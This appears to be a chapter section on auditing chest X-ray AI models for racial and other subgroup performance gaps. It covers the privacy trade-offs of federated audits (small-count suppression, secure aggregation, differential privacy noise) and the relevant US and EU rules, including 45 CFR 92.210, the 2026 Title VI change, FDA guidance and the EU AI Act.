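Bissoto and colleagues tested a way to look for gaps without relying on demographic records. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on 178,684 chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, a version of the Stanford collection with more than 80 details per image, and tested it on another 22,281. They began with an ordinary audit; the table gives some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the detection rates.

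| Test images | Number | Detection rate | Healthy images correctly cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 12,635 | 43% ± 2 | 94% | 0.85 |
| Asian patients | 2,418 | 48% ± 5 | 93% | 0.86 |
| Black patients | 1,164 | 60% ± 6 | 89% | 0.86 |
| Beam from back to front | 2,960 | 59% ± 5 | 93% | 0.90 |
| Beam from front to back | 16,032 | 46% ± 2 | 94% | 0.85 |

The model missed less disease in Black patients than in White patients but raised more false alarms, while the AUCs were almost equal. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the reverse for Black patients, although their result concerned models that label an X-ray as having no finding at all.

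The direction of the X-ray beam mattered about as much as race. A front-to-back beam magnifies the heart's outline, which makes an enlarged heart harder to judge. Bissoto and colleagues warn that differences between the sexes can also come from other factors, such as tubes and lines visible in the image. An audit by sex or race may therefore find a real gap without identifying its cause.

They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the test images into 15 subgroups, based on the model's predictions and a second network's description of each image. Detection rates ranged from 10% to 98% across these subgroups, compared with 39% to 60% across subgroups based on recorded details. Part of that spread arises because the clustering used the model's predictions. In the subgroup with a 98% detection rate, the model flagged nearly every image and correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. But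 the AUC, which does not depend on the cut-off, also varied widely, from 0.67 to 0.89.

Most of the subgroups reflected how staff took the image or what equipment was visible in it. "Pacific Islander" was the only ethnic category with a significant link to any of them. Two subgroups with similar recorded details differed by 24 percentage points in detection rate, and nobody could tell why. The search can find failures that no one thought to look for, but it cannot replace an audit by race. A model could miss more disease in Black patients within every subgroup, and comparing the subgroups would not show it.

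### Counts from each hospital

Suppose three hospitals do have matching labels and test a shared model on new patients. Group X has 4,000 patients with the disease and group Y has 40.

| Hospital | Group Y patients with disease | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Small | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 32 | 8 |

In the simplest audit, each hospital sends its row to a coordinator. The rows show where the model fails and for whom, and the coordinator can ask a hospital about a strange result. But the middle hospital's row describes three people, so a colleague or relative of one of them may be able to work out that person's diagnosis.

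Organisations that publish health statistics often suppress small counts to protect privacy. The US agency that runs Medicare, for example, does not allow researchers to publish counts of 1 to 10 from its data. HIPAA sets no such number, though an expert who assesses whether data are de-identified may choose one. Suppressing a single cell is not enough if a reader can recover it by subtraction. If the small hospital published that the model detected 26 of 32 cases, anyone could calculate that it missed six.

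Under the Medicare threshold, the three hospitals could not publish group Y's detection rate even after adding up their counts, because the model missed only eight of the 40 patients. They could publish it if the model had missed nobody, or if it had missed at least 11 and detected at least 11. The threshold is meant to protect small groups, but it would keep the audit from showing how well the model works for them. Merging group Y into "other" would let the hospitals publish a combined rate, but group Y's own rate would still be hidden.

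### Encrypted totals

Secure aggregation can hide these rows, just as it can hide each site's gap in FairFed. The coordinator then sees only the totals, 32 detected and 8 missed, so the middle hospital doesn't have to show anyone its row of three.

Nobody can inspect the rows, so if one hospital has filed most of its group Y patients under "other", the group's total will be too small and the coordinator will have no way to notice. The hospitals need to test their category mapping beforehand, ideally on invented records with known answers. They also have to decide in advance what to count. Calculating an AUC, for instance, requires counts of patients in each range of scores, not just the numbers above and below one cut-off.

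Exact totals can still expose a patient. Suppose the hospitals repeat the audit after adding one patient from group Y to the test set, and the totals change from 32 detected and 8 missed to 32 detected and 9 missed. Anyone who knows who was added can infer that this patient has the disease and that the model missed it. The small hospital can also subtract its own counts from the totals. Since it holds 32 of the original 40 patients, this gives it the combined results for the other eight.

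### How much noise costs an audit

Differential privacy protects against comparisons like these by adding random noise to each count before release. The standard choice for a count is Laplace noise, which is most likely to be close to zero and becomes exponentially less likely as it gets larger. One patient can change the number detected by at most one, so the hospitals release

$$\tilde c=c+\mathrm{Laplace}\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{\sqrt2}{\varepsilon}$$

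where $c$ is the true count. At an epsilon of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 2.8 patients, whatever the size of the group. If the number of patients with disease is already known, dividing by it gives the error in the detection rate. That is 7 percentage points for group Y's 40 patients and 0.07 points for group X's 4,000.

The audit has another source of error that has nothing to do with privacy. The 40 patients are a sample of all the patients in group Y whom the model might assess, and another 40 would give a different result. With $n$ patients and a true detection rate $p$, the standard deviation of this sampling error is

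$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a detection rate of 80%, the two errors compare as follows, in percentage points.

| Patients with disease | Sampling error | Privacy noise at epsilon 0.5 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 4,000 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.64 |

For group Y, noise widens a rough 95% range from 12 points either side of the estimate to 19. But even without noise, if the model detects 90% of cases in group X and 80% in group Y, the range for group Y runs from about 68% to 92%, so the audit is too small to rule out equal detection rates. The noise and the sampling error are equal at 50 patients, and the noise matters less as the number of patients grows beyond that. With 200 patients, a gap of 10 points would probably show up even in the noisy results.

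Finding more test patients therefore helps in two ways, and a federation can find more than any single hospital can. The partners could also combine results from several years, as long as the model has not changed during that time.

These figures are for a single count, but a real audit needs several. Each patient belongs to only one racial category, so releasing a noisy count for every category uses no more of the privacy budget than releasing one. But each patient also has a sex and an age band, so the three breakdowns must share the budget. If the hospitals split a total epsilon of 0.5 equally among them, the noise for a group of 40 would rise from 7 percentage points to 21. Repeating the audit on the same patients also uses more of the budget, but auditing new patients does not add to the earlier patients' privacy loss.

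The calculation also treats the number of patients with disease in group Y, 40, as public. If that number is sensitive, it needs noise too, and the privacy budget has to cover both numbers. Finally, the calculation assumes that the hospitals add noise once to the total, each contributing a share under secure aggregation. If all three instead add the full amount to their own counts, the error for group Y grows to about 12 points.

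A federation can use different methods for different audiences. Staff inside each hospital can use exact local counts, since HIPAA permits quality assessment. The partners can exchange encrypted totals. Noise is most useful for published results, because the federation cannot control who reads them or what else those readers know.

### Section 92.210 and clinical decision tools

American law gives hospitals a reason to do such audits but does not specify a method. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. In May 2024 HHS applied this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools" in a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210. The term covers any method a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, from an AI model to a paper flowchart,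 but not tools for billing or scheduling.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024) describes hospitals' duties when they use patient care tools. Hospitals must not discriminate through their use of these tools, and they must make reasonable and continuing efforts to identify any that use "input variables or factors" measuring race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the last two duties.

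These duties are awkward to apply to image models. FairLoRA uses the patient's group to make a diagnosis, so a hospital that adopted it would have to identify it and address the risks. An ordinary X-ray model receives only pixels. Such models can detect race from the pixels, so one could argue that the image is a factor that measures race, but HHS wrote the rule with explicit variables in mind. The general prohibition would still apply to the hospital. According to Crowell & Moring, HHS also expects a hospital that knows or should know that a tool could discriminate to consult public sources or ask the developer. Given the published evidence on chest X-rays, few radiology departments could plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk.

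The regulation does not require a statistical audit, any particular remedy or access to the developer's training data. HHS judges each complaint separately and may consider the hospital's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, warns in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that much depends on how HHS interprets "reasonable efforts", which the rule does not define. A small rural hospital might meet the standard by reading the developer's results for each group, while a university hospital that helped train the model would find it harder to justify never having checked the model for bias among its own patients.

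Section 92.210 remains in force, although a court has struck down other parts of the 2024 rule. In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi voided provisions to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS listed the affected provisions in a June notice (Federal Register, 2026), which does not include Section 92.210 among them, and confirmed that the rest of the rule still applies. HHS also announced that it would keep enforcing the protections for race, colour, national origin, age and disability, and the sex discrimination protections that the court did not void.

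It is unclear how actively the department will do so. Shortly before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology told its members that the department's intentions had become less clear because of changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance. The College still advised them to document how they assess their tools.

### The 2026 change to Title VI

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. For six decades, the regulations under it also covered *disparate impact*, where a practice that looks neutral unintentionally harms one group more than another. A diagnostic model that misses more disease in Black patients is a plausible example. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its Title VI regulations, with immediate effect.

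HHS gave two main reasons. It concluded that the old provisions went beyond the statute, which it reads as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, and it argued that they encouraged hospitals and others to balance outcomes by race to avoid trouble with regulators. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, reports that HHS also cited other reasons in the rule, including constitutional concerns and the cost of compliance. HHS issued the rule without first inviting public comment.

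Critics had already objected to a similar rule that the Department of Justice (2025) issued the previous December. In *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights*, the health law scholar Sara Rosenbaum (2026) argues that the statute prohibits "discrimination" without limiting it to intentional acts. Officials who wrote the first regulations, soon after Congress passed the law, took it to cover effects as well. She also worries that the government's hostility to racial classifications could threaten the collection of data by race, which is needed to measure racial gaps. NHeLP predicts that discriminatory effects in health care will become harder to identify and remedy.

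The practical change is smaller than it may seem, because patients have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001. Only the government could enforce those provisions, and HHS has now given that up. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional. If a hospital found a large gap, discussed it and did nothing, investigators could use the record of that discussion, although knowing about a gap is not the same as intending it.

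The July rule does not amend section 92.210, so hospitals have the same duties as before to identify tools and reduce risks. LeadingAge confirms that the changes are limited to Title VI, whereas section 92.210 implements Section 1557 and also covers sex, age and disability.

But the rule may indirectly weaken section 92.210's protection against racial discrimination. Section 1557 defines prohibited discrimination partly by reference to Title VI and to older laws on sex, age and disability. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, the court reasoned that HHS could not give sex discrimination a broader meaning under Section 1557 than it has in the older law on sex. A hospital accused of using a racially biased model could similarly argue that Section 1557 now prohibits only intentional racial discrimination. Rosenbaum, however, considers disparate impact a core feature of Section 1557.

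The courts have not settled the question. CHLPI (2025), a health law centre at Harvard, describes a case in which people with HIV sued under Section 1557 and the older disability law. They argued that an insurance plan had a disparate impact on them by making them use mail-order pharmacies. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the parties ended it before the court ruled. For now, a hospital is probably more likely to face federal action over a model that fails older or disabled patients than over an unintended racial gap.

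Another part of the July change matters more for methods that treat groups differently than for audits, which count errors by race without changing any patient's care. According to LeadingAge, HHS removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they had not served adequately. A hospital considering a lower cut-off for one race can no longer cite that provision in its defence.

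### What the FDA expects to see

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before companies can sell them in the United States. Congress exempted some clinical decision software from this review in 2016, but not software that analyses medical images. A federation can publish a model for research without FDA authorisation, but a company generally needs authorisation to sell it for diagnosis.

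Subgroup results are legally required for some imaging software. The regulation for medical image analysers, which mark suspected abnormalities for a radiologist, requires test data with enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance and a confidence interval for each. Its examples include cohorts with other diseases or with images acquired in different ways, but it does not mention race.

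Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends that developers test performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, clinical site and equipment, and tell users about any group for which the device works less well. Such guidance is not binding, but a developer who ignores it can expect questions from reviewers.

Little of this information has reached hospitals. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of FDA-authorised AI devices in which race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of devices, results by age group for fewer than 19%, and social or economic factors for fewer than 1%. FDA reviewers may see more than developers publish. But a hospital that has to make reasonable efforts under section 92.210 often has no developer figures to rely on, so it has to test the model on its own patients.

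### Bias audits under the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to correct them. The training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the system's intended patients and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Most diagnostic imaging software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment.

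In federated learning, the developer cannot inspect the hospitals' archives for bias. Each hospital would have to examine its own images and labels and send counts by patient group. Totals across all sites could show how many patients of each age and sex the model was trained on, but not whether one hospital's labels were worse than another's.

The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health and disability, which might prevent developers from looking for the bias they are supposed to correct. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 of the EU AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why they needed them and delete them once they have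 corrected the bias.

Federated audits fit well with the ban on passing the data to others, because each hospital can count the model's errors by patient ethnicity locally and share only the totals. A total for a group of three patients might still be personal data, so the hospitals would still need encryption, added noise or a minimum group size.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary" and to extend the permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, such as hospitals. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to keep the stricter wording. Under either version, a hospital would first have to show why less sensitive data were not enough. That should be easy for an audit by ethnicity, because measuring a gap between ethnic groups requires some record of who belongs to them.

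The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reported that month that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to most image models because it covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Their developers have until then to meet the standard for representative data. The Act does not require hospitals to start recording ethnicity, and many in Europe have never done so.
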